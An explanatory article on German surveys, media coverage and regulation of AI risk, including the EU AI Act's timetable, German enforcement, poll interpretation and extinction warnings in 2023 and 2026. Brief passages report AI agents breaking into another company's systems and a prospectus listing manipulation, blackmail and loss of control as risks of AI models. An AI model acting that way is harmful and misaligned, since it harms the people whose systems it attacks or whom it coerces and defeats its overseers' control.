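# German public opinion and media debate on AI risk and regulation

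## What is the AI Act, and who speaks for whom in the German debate?

The German debate about artificial intelligence (AI) reached the broad public after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Much of it concerns the AI Act, which the European Union (EU) passed in 2024. The Act is an EU regulation, so it directly binds companies and authorities in every member state, and it imposes stricter duties on riskier uses and models. Business associations and trade unions lobby over its details. Pollsters ask the public about it, and newspapers and broadcasters cover it alongside the much larger worry that AI could one day cause human extinction.

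### What the Act requires

Hardly any of the Act's rules apply to most AI software, such as spam filters. But the Act bans some uses outright. For example, an employer may not use software that infers employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

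High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. Some, such as programs that rank job applications, get the label because the Act lists their area of use. The law firm Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement as examples of these areas. Other systems count as high-risk because they are a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device. In both cases the maker must manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and complete a pre-sale check called a conformity assessment. For most of the listed uses, the maker does this check alone. Among those uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need an outside testing body.

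Transparency duties are lighter. Customers using an online shop's chat must be able to tell when a machine is answering, and a company that offers an image generator must put a machine-readable mark in the images.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those underlying ChatGPT, which can write, translate and program, and which other companies can build products on. Developers must document these models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for "systemic risks", reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This is the part of the Act aimed at frontier AI, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises it through its AI Office in Brussels.

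### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), was due to apply in stages, the last in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing that schedule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The European Parliament endorsed the AI part on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the national governments, followed on 29 June. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026.

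| Start date | What starts | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans; duty to train staff in using AI | unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models | unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including marks in the output of new generative systems | unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and for child abuse material | new |
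| 2 December 2026 | Marks in the output of generative systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

In December 2026, the bans, the model rules and the transparency duties apply, but the high-risk duties, which make up most of the Act, do not. The AI Office took on its full enforcement role, which matters for frontier AI, on 2 August 2026. The EU had kept that date, as ComplexDiscovery noted when the Council approved the package.

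The EU's official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Companies would have had to comply without knowing how to do so or which authority would oversee them. Some products will remain exempt well after the new dates. If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. Hiring software that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

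The Omnibus also changed the substance of the Act. It removed machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime, which directly affects German industry. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, so that a maker of industrial robots has one set of rules to follow. The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". Software that only makes a lift run more efficiently no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger people. Employers previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "take measures to support" that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. Relief for small firms now also covers somewhat larger ones.

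The package made the law stricter in two ways. The new ban covers "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude. It applies to providers whose systems are meant for this purpose, and to those whose systems foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. The AI Office also became the sole supervisor of most finished products built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as ChatGPT. A German authority that suspects a breach by such a product can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

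### Who enforces the Act in Germany

National authorities are responsible for everything else, and Germany was late in naming them. Each member state had to do so by 2 August 2025, according to the German government's bill, which the cabinet did not adopt until 11 February 2026. In committee, the governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted for the bill, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained, according to the report to the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The full Bundestag voted on 11 June, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the 16 federal states, cleared the law in July. The law, abbreviated KI-MIG, entered into force on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline.

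The law gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), until then best known for regulating electricity, gas, telecoms and post, instead of creating a new AI authority. On the day the law took effect, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) listed AI in the management of workers, in critical infrastructure and in education among the areas it will monitor. Authorities that already supervise a sector remain responsible for it. For example, BaFin, the financial regulator, oversees banks' credit-scoring systems, and the states' media authorities oversee the media. The Federal Network Agency covers whatever the law assigns to nobody else, coordinates the other authorities, and takes complaints from citizens, passing them on where necessary. It also runs an advice desk for companies and is setting up a "regulatory sandbox", where firms can test new systems under supervision.

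The states may hand oversight of their own public bodies to the Federal Network Agency or keep it, so the number of supervisors depends partly on them. *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, the digital industry association Bitkom's response to the Bundestag vote, called the agency's central role pragmatic but warned of a patchwork across the 16 states.

Germany has also founded an institute that studies frontier AI but does not enforce rules. The National Security Council, a committee of ministers under the chancellor, decided to create it on 8 June 2026. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) described its job as assessing the risks of AI and reviewing laws for crises. The government announced its launch in Berlin on 31 August. So far it is a "virtual" institution made up of existing capacity at two agencies. The Federal Office for Information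 Security (BSI) covers security, meaning attacks and misuse, and the Federal Network Agency covers safety.

That arrangement has a weakness, which Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. An institute of this kind depends on developers voluntarily showing it unreleased models. A developer may hesitate if one of the two host agencies also enforces the AI Act and could use what it learns to call in the Commission. The BSI has said that the institute will not regulate. Pralle and colleagues find this promising, but they would still have the institute share only general findings with its hosts. They also favour making it a state-owned company, which could pay specialists more than civil-service scales allow. Their benchmark for funding is the British AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year; German proposals run from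 €60 million to at least €75 million. The government has committed to none of this. On 27 October 2026 it told parliament that it had no concrete long-term plans yet for the institute's organisation, staff or funding, as the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported. It is also unsettled how far the institute will look beyond cyberattacks, for instance at biological weapons or at humans losing control of an AI system.

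### The organisations and their interests

Seven organisations come up often in the German debate over the Act. Bitkom represents the digital industry, from software start-ups to the German subsidiaries of American technology groups. Many of its members build or sell AI, so the Act is a direct cost to them. Bitkom is also one of Germany's most prolific publishers of surveys on digital subjects, so it both takes part in the debate and supplies evidence for it.

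The BDI, the Federation of German Industries, is an umbrella group for sector associations such as those of carmakers and machine builders. The companies it represents mostly put AI into products that other EU laws already regulate, and their main concern is overlap between those laws and the AI Act. The DIHK is the umbrella group for the local chambers of industry and commerce. German law requires nearly every commercial business outside the crafts to join a chamber, so the DIHK speaks for corner kiosks as well as Siemens. Most of its members will only ever use AI made by others.

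The TÜV-Verband's position is unusual for a business association because its members can earn money from regulation. They are the TÜV companies, which German drivers know from the regular car inspection and which also test lifts, boilers and medical devices for a fee. Each product that needs an independent conformity assessment is a possible order. The Omnibus has both advantages and drawbacks for them. Testing bodies licensed under existing product law may assess high-risk AI straight away, on certain conditions, and have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. But the EU also made clear that a manufacturer need not hire an outside tester merely because its product contains high-risk AI. The association may still be right about safety, on which its members have real expertise, but they would also gain business from any extra testing it calls for.

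The German Trade Union Confederation (DGB), an umbrella group of eight unions, represents employees. Its two largest members are IG Metall, which organises workers in the car, machinery and steel industries, and ver.di, which covers services from hospitals and banks to the post and the public sector. Workers in these unions mostly encounter AI as something that management introduces and that may rate or replace their work.

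The unions' strongest influence over workplace AI comes through works councils, which are older than the AI Act. Staff may elect one in any German workplace with at least five permanent employees. Works councils are legally separate from the unions, though many council members belong to a union. Under a right called co-determination, the employer needs the council's agreement on certain matters, including technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This covers much AI software, which tends to log what its users do. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system may bring in an expert at the employer's expense. The AI Act adds a weaker right by requiring employers to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system. This duty is in the postponed part of the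 Act and starts in December 2027.

### How to read a survey of 1,000 people

None of the seven has a mandate from the public at large. For that they turn to surveys, some of which they pay for themselves. A typical German survey on AI questions about 1,000 people, and that is enough for a fair estimate, provided the pollster draws them at random. The usual measure of the remaining uncertainty is the margin of sampling error:

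$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the share of respondents who gave an answer and *n* is the number of respondents. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if a pollster drew many random samples from the same population, about 95 in 100 would give a result within this margin of the true share. Suppose 49% of 1,006 respondents agree with a statement. Then 0.49 × 0.51 is 0.2499. Dividing by 1,006 gives 0.000248, taking the square root gives 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. The true share probably lies between 46% and 52%, so the poll is not enough evidence for a headline about "a minority of Germans".

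A survey's margin of error depends on the number of people asked and not on the size of the country, which is why 1,000 people can stand for some 70 million adults. The margin is wider for smaller groups. Among 150 respondents under 30, it is 8 points for a share near one half. Between two surveys of 1,000 people, a change of less than about 4 points may be chance.

All of this assumes a random sample, which many pollsters no longer draw. They recruit volunteers from online panels and select or weight them to match the population by age, sex and region. The formula is at best a rough guide for such a sample. The sample also misses people who rarely go online, which is a problem when the subject is AI. Telephone surveys can reach them, but most people called decline to take part, and those who do take part may give a live interviewer the answer that sounds more respectable.

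The wording of a question can change a poll result by far more than 3 points. People tend to agree with a statement an interviewer puts to them, but less readily when the question mentions a drawback. More people will say yes to "Should independent experts test AI for safety?" than to the same question with "even if new products then reach Germany later" added.

The sponsor also decides which questions to ask and which answers to publish. An association of testing companies has an incentive to ask about testing, while an association of software makers has an incentive to ask whether rules hold back innovation. Both could honestly report majority support for their positions from the same 1,000 people.

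## What do Germans fear from AI, and which rules do they want?

More Germans see AI as an opportunity than as a danger, yet large majorities want tighter control of it. About half fear that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity. Most of these findings come from surveys that Bitkom and the TÜV-Verband paid for in 2026. Worry seems to have grown over the year, but it is hard to tell by how much, partly because Bitkom reworded its questions.

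### Everyday worries

Bitkom Research, the polling company of the Bitkom association, telephoned 1,003 people aged 16 and over between 16 February and 15 March 2026 and asked whether they saw AI more as an opportunity or a danger. According to Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), 69% chose opportunity and 27% danger. People under 30 were the most positive, at 81% to 17%, while those aged 65 and over split 58% to 37%. The report doesn't break down the results by party, so it doesn't show whether AfD voters, for example, fear AI more than others do.

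Respondents could also pick any number of worries from a list. Half picked false information that is hard to recognise, and half picked too few rules and controls for AI. Almost as many (49%) worried that AI would gain too much power. The safety of personal data (43%), lack of transparency (42%) and wrong results (41%) came next. Fewer feared that AI would manipulate them (27%) or that using it would make them stupid (24%).

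People were less worried than in 2025 about several of AI's everyday faults. The share who found it opaque fell from 51% to 42%, and fear of manipulation fell from 34% to 27%. The share with no worries rose from 5% to 11%. But concern about AI's power also rose, from 44% to 49%, though that increase is only just larger than chance could explain.

In the same interviews, 42% said they would rather live in a world without AI. Since 69% saw AI as an opportunity, at least 11% must have given both answers. Bitkom's *KI macht Spaß* (2026) reported that the share who would prefer a world without AI was 32% among people who use AI and 58% among those who do not. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, concluded that knowledge is the best remedy for unease and called for AI courses from primary school to adult education.

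The figures fit that view, but they would look the same if people who dislike AI avoided it, and 44% of non-users gave lack of trust as a reason. A survey of more than 2,000 people by the Technical University of Darmstadt and the pollster YouGov also provides evidence against Wintergerst's view. *Those who understand AI better are more afraid of losing their jobs* (2026) found that a better understanding of AI went with more fear of job loss, and that this fear depends on how far software could take over a person's tasks. Knowing more about AI may reduce some fears and increase others.

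Job loss ranks low among the worries of working people as a whole. Bitkom asked 550 of them about the drawbacks of AI at their workplace, and 22% said their job could disappear. By comparison, 62% complained that nobody knows who is responsible for the AI's mistakes, 59% complained that nobody knows where the data goes, and 55% expected less human contact. But 22% also said their company had already cut jobs or left them unfilled because of AI.

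### Extinction and loss of control

Bitkom's next survey, published on 10 November 2026 as *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), asked 1,006 people aged 16 and over about much larger dangers. Of these, 49% feared that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Not-Aus-Schalter für alle KI-Systeme?* (2026). The share was 61% among people aged 65 and over and 34% among those under 30, a gap far too wide to be chance. Four in five respondents also saw AI in the wrong hands as a danger to humanity.

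The 49% figure does not show how likely respondents think extinction is, or how they rank it beside more ordinary worries. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely and someone who expects it within ten years can both say they fear it "could" happen. Bitkom's spring list does not show the ranking either, because it did not include extinction. The closest item was AI gaining too much power, which by coincidence 49% also chose.

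Bitkom got a similar result when it asked respondents how they themselves felt about AI systems that plan, decide and act on their own. 47% were mainly confident and 49% were mainly worried. Confidence was about the same among people under 30 (58%) and those aged 30 to 49 (57%), but much lower among those aged 65 and over (34%). The oldest group was also less likely to use AI. In spring, 30% of them used it at least occasionally, compared with 78% of people aged 30 to 49.

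The TÜV-Verband published even higher figures two weeks later, from an online survey by the pollster Forsa, also among people aged 16 and over. Neiss (2026), in *TÜV-KI-Studie 2026*, reported that 81% feared AI systems could escape human control. Some 92% expected AI to cause a sharp rise in cyberattacks, and 88% worried that a few AI companies would gain too much influence. The sample was probably roughly 1,020 people, because Neiss gives 248 respondents as 30% of AI users, and AI users as 81% of everyone surveyed.

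Loss of control is a milder prospect than extinction, which alone could explain much of the gap between 81% and 49%. The question format probably matters too, because people tick fewer items on a long list, such as Bitkom's in spring, than they agree with when asked about each statement separately, in an interview or online.

People are also less cautious in practice than their stated concerns suggest. In the TÜV-Verband's survey, 85% had rather large or very large concerns about giving personal data to AI services. Yet 30% of AI users had already shared personal or confidential information about themselves or others, and more than half of those had shared health data. Still, 61% of users had at some point gone without a service or feature to protect their privacy.

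In a September 2026 Forsa survey for the broadcasters RTL and ntv, a large majority saw possible misuse of AI as a danger to democracy, according to the FinanzNachrichten report *Umfrage* (2026).

### Did opinion turn during 2026?

Two of Bitkom's figures, side by side, suggest a collapse in confidence. In the survey it published in April, 69% saw AI as an opportunity. In November the share was 56%. To find out whether a fall of 13 points could be chance, one combines the uncertainty of both surveys:

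$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{1003} + \frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{1006}} \approx 0.042$$

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the fall. But Bitkom also changed the question. In spring it asked people to choose between "opportunity" and "danger", without saying for whom. In November the choice was between an opportunity and a risk *for humanity*. Someone who likes AI for recipes and translations might think of those uses when answering the first question, and of weapons or mass unemployment when answering the second. The November survey also asked about extinction and emergency switches, which could have made respondents more pessimistic if those questions came first. "Risk" is also a milder word than "danger" and so easier to choose.

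All of this would tend to lower the share who choose opportunity, and the two surveys provide no way to separate that effect from a true change of mind. The share fell from 81% to 66% among people under 30 and from 58% to 49% among those aged 65 and over, but the groups are too small to tell which moved more, so comparing them does not help much either.

Questions that the sponsors repeated provide better evidence. Bitkom had also asked its spring question a year earlier, when 74% saw AI as an opportunity and 23% as a danger, according to its *Ein Drittel nutzt KI mindestens einmal pro Woche* (2026). Opinion had therefore begun to cool slightly before the warnings and security incidents of the summer and autumn. The TÜV-Verband reports a bigger shift, with the share who see risks in AI that nobody can currently assess rising from 79% in 2025 to 90% in 2026, several times what chance could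 explain. Agreement with that statement is a weak measure of fear, since even an enthusiast could agree, but the rise still shows that opinion changed.

Worry probably increased in 2026, but by less than the fall from 69% to 56% suggests. The longer trend is not a steady decline, since Bitkom reported in an older release that 68% mainly saw opportunities, up from 48% three years earlier.

Figures on AI use show even more clearly how changing a question can change the result. Bitkom put the share of AI users at 40% in 2024, 68% in 2025 and 58% in 2026. The latest drop is unlikely to mean that many people gave up AI, because Bitkom had changed the question to ask about regular use. A note on its chart says so, although the accompanying text compares 2026 only with 2024. The TÜV-Verband counts everyone who has ever used or tried generative AI, and its figure rose from 53% to 65% to 81% over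 the same three years. Someone who used ChatGPT once would be included in the 81% but perhaps not in the 58%. The news report *Vier von fünf nutzen KI* (2026) based its headline that four in five people use AI on the 81%, even though that figure includes people who have only tried it.

### The rules that people support

Almost any proposal to control AI wins a majority in these surveys. Several of the most popular ones are already partly law.

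| Proposal | Support | Sponsor and date | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report serious AI safety incidents | 95% | TÜV-Verband, November 2026 | Applies to the most powerful models |
| Mandatory independent tests before high-risk systems go into use | 94% | TÜV-Verband, November 2026 | Makers may check most of the listed uses themselves |
| Emergency off switch for all AI systems | 92% | Bitkom, November 2026 | A means of stopping high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
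| New tests after major changes or updates | 91% | TÜV-Verband, November 2026 | New assessment of high-risk systems, often by the maker |
| Stricter rules for particularly capable AI | 85% | Bitkom, November 2026 | Extra duties for the most powerful models |
| Worldwide rules for AI ("very important") | 70% | *Internationale Politik*, October 2026 | Binding only in the EU market |
| Pause in AI development | 64% | SZ Dossier, September 2026 | Nothing |

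Almost all respondents (92%) wanted an off switch for "all AI systems". *Not-Aus für KI*, published by manage it, reported support above 90% in every age group, so young people who do not fear extinction want one too. But "all AI systems" would include spam filters, and the 92% does not show whether respondents had in mind a button on a machine or a way to shut down a model running in several data centres at once.

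Respondents' wishes differ most from the law on independent testing. When the TÜV-Verband asked who could most reliably test the safety of AI systems, 55% named independent testing organisations and only 6% the manufacturers. Calls for stricter rules are harder to interpret, because Bitkom's spring report contains no question about whether respondents had heard of the AI Act. The 50% who worried about too few rules may have found the Act too weak or not known that it existed.

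Support for a pause needs the most careful interpretation. In a YouGov survey of 2,161 people for SZ Dossier, the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung's newsletter service for readers in politics and business, 64% were in favour, 20% were against, and the rest took no side. The wording of the question presupposed that experts doubt whether anyone can control the risks, which gives respondents a reason to say yes before they have thought about the matter. Widely reported warnings about AI before the poll also helped to raise support.

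*Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), a report by the Protestant news agency epd, has "pause" in its headline but describes the demand as one for slower development. A person could well want slower development but reject a pause. Still, supporters' lead is large enough that they would remain ahead, by 49% to 35%, if a more balanced question moved 15 points from their side to the other.

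Forsa's October poll for *Internationale Politik*, the journal of the German Council on Foreign Relations, covered a less divisive subject, since hardly anyone has a reason to oppose worldwide rules in principle. But the 70% figure includes only respondents who chose "very important", so it is a stricter measure than a simple yes.

### What the sponsors gain

The TÜV-Verband, whose members sell independent tests, has the most obvious interest in its own results. In September 2026, *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* used the previous year's 79% to introduce a new product. Two days after the first reports on the 2026 study, the TÜV companies announced that their joint AI certification programme would begin regular operation in 2027. The announcement, *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, cites the study's finding that 73% consider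 voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. The association's white paper *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* also calls for independent tests of frontier AI.

The reported preference for outside testers is still believable, because Forsa is an established pollster and Germans have trusted the TÜV with their cars for decades. The survey doesn't show how much people would pay for the tests or how long they would wait for products.

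Bitkom's interest is more mixed. The findings that 49% fear extinction and 42% favour a world without AI are bad publicity for its members who sell AI, so there is less reason to suspect that Bitkom shaped the results. Wintergerst blamed the loss of trust on both "theoretical alarmism" and real security incidents, and said that safety must now become a priority alongside performance. He also welcomed Germany's new AI safety institute. Stricter rules for "particularly capable" AI would put little burden on most Bitkom members, since few companies build such models, though the members include German subsidiaries of some that do.

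Bitkom's commercial interest shows more clearly in its questions about where AI comes from. In spring, 72% agreed that Germany depends too much on the United States for AI, and 67% said they would like to use AI from Germany. The statement about German AI didn't mention price or quality. In practice, 71% of AI users used ChatGPT and 4% used Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. In its report, Bitkom recommends support for European providers and "innovation-friendly" regulation.

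### Surveys with less at stake

People accept AI as a tool but do not want it to make decisions, according to TechnikRadar, a recurring survey of attitudes to technology. It is published by acatech, the German academy of science and engineering, which sells neither AI nor tests. For each edition, Forsa selects German speakers aged 16 and over at random and questions them online. acatech's *Was die Deutschen über Technik denken* (2025) had 2,003 participants and concentrated on AI and digital change. Its next edition, *What Germans think about technology* (2026), had 2,009 and concentrated on security. The two editions show no growing pessimism about technology in general.

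Most people are content to let AI translate a letter but become uneasy when it acts on its own. This would explain why the commercial surveys found opinion evenly split on self-directed AI in November, when a majority still saw AI as an opportunity, and why they found an off switch popular even with young people. It also suggests that the alarming figures of 2026 reflect concern about AI in particular rather than a general German hostility to new technology.

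The Digitalbarometer of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt, 2025) is the most precise source. It surveyed 9,031 people aged 14 and over, some by telephone and some online. The large sample reduces the margin of error to about 1 percentage point, and the telephone interviews reach people who are rarely on the internet. But the interviews ended in early March 2025, so the results can only serve as a baseline for the changes of 2026.

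International comparison has the same limit. The consultancy EY (2025), which advises companies on AI, surveyed 15,060 people in 15 countries, including more than 1,000 in Germany, about how AI already affects daily life. The survey ended in February 2025, so it cannot show whether Germans were more alarmed than their neighbours by the events of 2026.

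## How have German media covered generative AI and warnings of human extinction?

German media covered AI mainly as a business story before ChatGPT, and companies still dominated the coverage in the year after its release. Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity made headlines in two waves, in the spring of 2023 and the autumn of 2026. In 2023 the large newspapers reported the warnings widely, but often without endorsing them. By 2026 AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and some German experts called the warnings justified. It is much less clear whether the coverage changed what Germans think.

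### Coverage before ChatGPT

*Wie Deutschland über Algorithmen schreibt* (Fischer and Puschmann, 2021), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, covers more than 16,000 articles about algorithms published from 2005 to 2020 in leading media and specialist blogs. The researchers sorted the articles by topic modelling, in which a program finds words that often occur together and researchers then work out which topic each group of words stands for. Business topics made up 42.5% of the coverage, social and political topics 31.5%, and technology 26%. The tone was mostly positive, and new products were by far the most common reason for an article.

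*Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, 2022) applied the same method to 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021. The study is part of the Meinungsmonitor Künstliche Intelligenz (MeMo:KI), a research project that tracks media coverage and public opinion on AI. The sample included regional newspapers, but only articles that mentioned AI in the headline or opening paragraph. Economic topics again came first, with about 32% of the coverage, while ethics and society had about 10%. Utopias and dystopias of a future with AI made up less than 3%, a smaller share than AI in novels and films.

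Topic modelling does not measure tone, so an article that the program files under business may still be critical. But the study shows how much the coverage depended on events. Coverage peaked in early 2019, after the German government published its AI strategy, fell sharply when the coronavirus pandemic began, and recovered in 2021 when the Commission proposed the AI Act. Some papers hardly covered the subject. The national print edition of the tabloid Bild had 20 such articles in four years, compared with 380 in the printed Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a conservative daily.

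### The first year of ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release multiplied German media coverage of AI within weeks. In 2022, Germany's 34 leading print and online news outlets published an average of 113 articles a month about AI, according to MeMo:KI counts in the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung's *Veröffentlichte Artikel über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024). They published 552 in February 2023 and 674 in May. Most of the increase therefore came before the first widely known call for a pause in AI development, at the end of March.

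*Künstliche Intelligenz im medialen Diskurs* (Grittmann, Brink and Kann, 2025) analysed 2,217 articles that nine outlets published between December 2022 and November 2023. At least a third of each article had to deal with AI. The outlets range from the left-wing taz to the conservative Die Welt, but include no tabloids or television programmes. Coders used fixed rules to record what had prompted each article. The Otto Brenner Stiftung, IG Metall's research foundation, published the study, which concentrates on social justice.

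| What prompted the article | All nine outlets | FAZ | taz | tagesschau.de |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on AI, its risks and opportunities | 26.9% | 26.0% | 24.8% | 15.5% |
| Use of AI, for example in schools or offices | 25.7% | 26.5% | 35.8% | 16.7% |
| News from the AI industry | 23.5% | 30.6% | 8.8% | 44.0% |
| Political demands, debates and decisions | 10.1% | 6.8% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| Misuse of AI | 3.3% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
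| Research on AI models | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Protests and lawsuits | 2.4% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Other | 5.2% | 3.6% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| *Number of articles* | *2,217* | *585* | *137* | *84* |

Tagesschau.de, the news website of the public broadcaster ARD, gave company news a larger share of its coverage than any of the other eight outlets did, even though it does not rely on business readers as the FAZ partly does. Its sample is small, but the gap between it and taz is far too wide to be due to chance.

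A program counted 24,263 mentions of people and organisations, and these also came mostly from business (67%), followed by politics (18%), science (13%), and trade unions and other civil society groups (2%). OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, made up almost a fifth of all mentions. The count doesn't show how often companies were quoted, since a report on a new version of ChatGPT may name OpenAI ten times without quoting anyone from the company. In articles that touched on social justice, the share of business fell to 58% and that of politics rose to 25%.

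About 27% of the articles raised such social consequences, many in only a sentence or two. The share was by far the highest in taz, at 44.5%. Grittmann and colleagues also found that articles praising AI's contribution to fairness and progress far outnumbered those calling for more democratic control. They give no overall ratio of risk to benefit because their coders put opinions about both into one category.

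They also did not count how often journalists mentioned extinction, a theme they came across while reading the 600 or so articles on social justice. *Diversität in der Berichterstattung über die sozialen Folgen Künstlicher Intelligenz*, by Brink and Grittmann, also uses about 600 articles from nine outlets and the same twelve months, so it is hardly independent evidence. Both samples end in November 2023, so they cannot show whether company news still dominated in 2025 or 2026.

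### Spring 2023: the open letter and the one-sentence statement

At the end of March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Around 2,000 AI experts, scientists and technology executives had signed it. Der Spiegel and Die Zeit covered the warning on 29 March, the left-liberal Frankfurter Rundschau on 31 March and Die Welt on 1 April. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The same day, the FAZ published an article about alarming statements by AI developers.

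By then extinction was already a familiar theme in German newspapers. The FAZ had discussed it on 6 May, citing the film *The Matrix*. Die Zeit followed on 29 May with an article that mentioned the Terminator, Frankenstein and Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who cannot stop the broom he has enchanted. It also discussed which jobs would disappear, and argued that technology always reflects human interests and power.

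The papers reported as fact that prominent people had issued a warning, but Grittmann and colleagues found that commentary on whether the warning was right often kept a critical distance. Their examples are the FAZ article of 6 May, the Die Welt article of 1 April and a Die Zeit article of 2 November 2023, so scepticism did not depend on a paper's politics. The centre-left Süddeutsche Zeitung was the bluntest. On 16 April it complained that voices of reason were hard to find and called visions of both apocalypse and salvation publicity for the AI industry.

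Calls for restraint in regulation also continued. On 2 November tagesschau.de reported on the first international AI safety summit, near Milton Keynes in England, where 30 states took part. The article included a plea to give AI development enough room and not hamper it too much with regulation.

AI's present harms also drew a burst of coverage that year. On 30 August 2023, Focus, Der Spiegel, taz, Die Welt and Die Zeit covered a legal opinion from Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, and the Frankfurter Rundschau followed a day later. The agency wanted users of AI, such as employers, to have to prove that a system had not discriminated. Like the reports on the open letter, these featured a well-known figure, the agency's head Ferda Ataman, making a demand that was easy to summarise.

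### Autumn 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, trained new models at Anthropic, the American company behind the chatbot Claude. In September 2026 he resigned and explained his reasons on X. German-language media reported the story on 9 September, with small but important differences between their accounts.

The technology news site heise online (2026) put a quotation from Coxon on a picture of a dissolving robot. He said that the people who develop AI firmly believe it could wipe us out by the end of the decade. The news agency epd, in *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung*, attributed the belief to developers at Anthropic and did not mention the end of the decade. Both made clear that they were reporting one man's account of what his colleagues think. The word "could" also matters, because a developer may believe that extinction is possible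 but unlikely.

The headline of *Anthropic-Forscher tritt zurück* (2026), from the commercial broadcaster RTL, was looser. It quoted Coxon as saying that AI is playing with our lives and added, outside the quotation marks, that AI can hack everything, which a reader could take for an established fact. In its summary, however, RTL puts the blame on the leading American companies, whose conduct Coxon considers irresponsible. Euronews' *„Spiel mit unserem Leben“* (2026) has a similar quotation in its headline but does not say that AI is doing the playing, and says that Coxon "warns" of a catastrophe.

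The story grew because a senior researcher who had stayed at Anthropic backed up part of it. The researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a blog post calling for slower development. He wanted outside teams to have broad access to the leading American companies, democracies to agree on common rules, and the world to coordinate the pace of development, with a halt if dangers appear.

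On 14 September the Science Media Center Germany, which supplies journalists with expert comments, published *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026), in which nine researchers comment on his proposals. The nine include computer scientists and legal scholars, and most work at German institutions. According to the centre's summary, they consider the proposals sensible but in need of more work, think they should build on existing regulation, and see the risks as real but hardly measurable.

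The warnings then appeared in business news. RTL's *Anthropic warnt* (2026) reported on 29 September that Anthropic's share prospectus lists manipulation, blackmail, loss of control and, in the extreme case, a danger to humanity among the risks of its own models.

The German coverage from September 2026 treated the warnings more seriously than the Süddeutsche Zeitung had in April 2023. But RTL, heise online and epd are not among the nine outlets that Grittmann and colleagues studied, so part of the difference may come from comparing different outlets.

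### Marketing, distraction or justified alarm?

Critics say the warnings serve as marketing, because a company that calls its product a possible danger to humanity also tells customers and investors that the product is immensely powerful. The Süddeutsche Zeitung made this point in 2023. In 2026, the Science Media Center's editors added another motive, which is that companies that have warned in advance may be better protected when something goes wrong.

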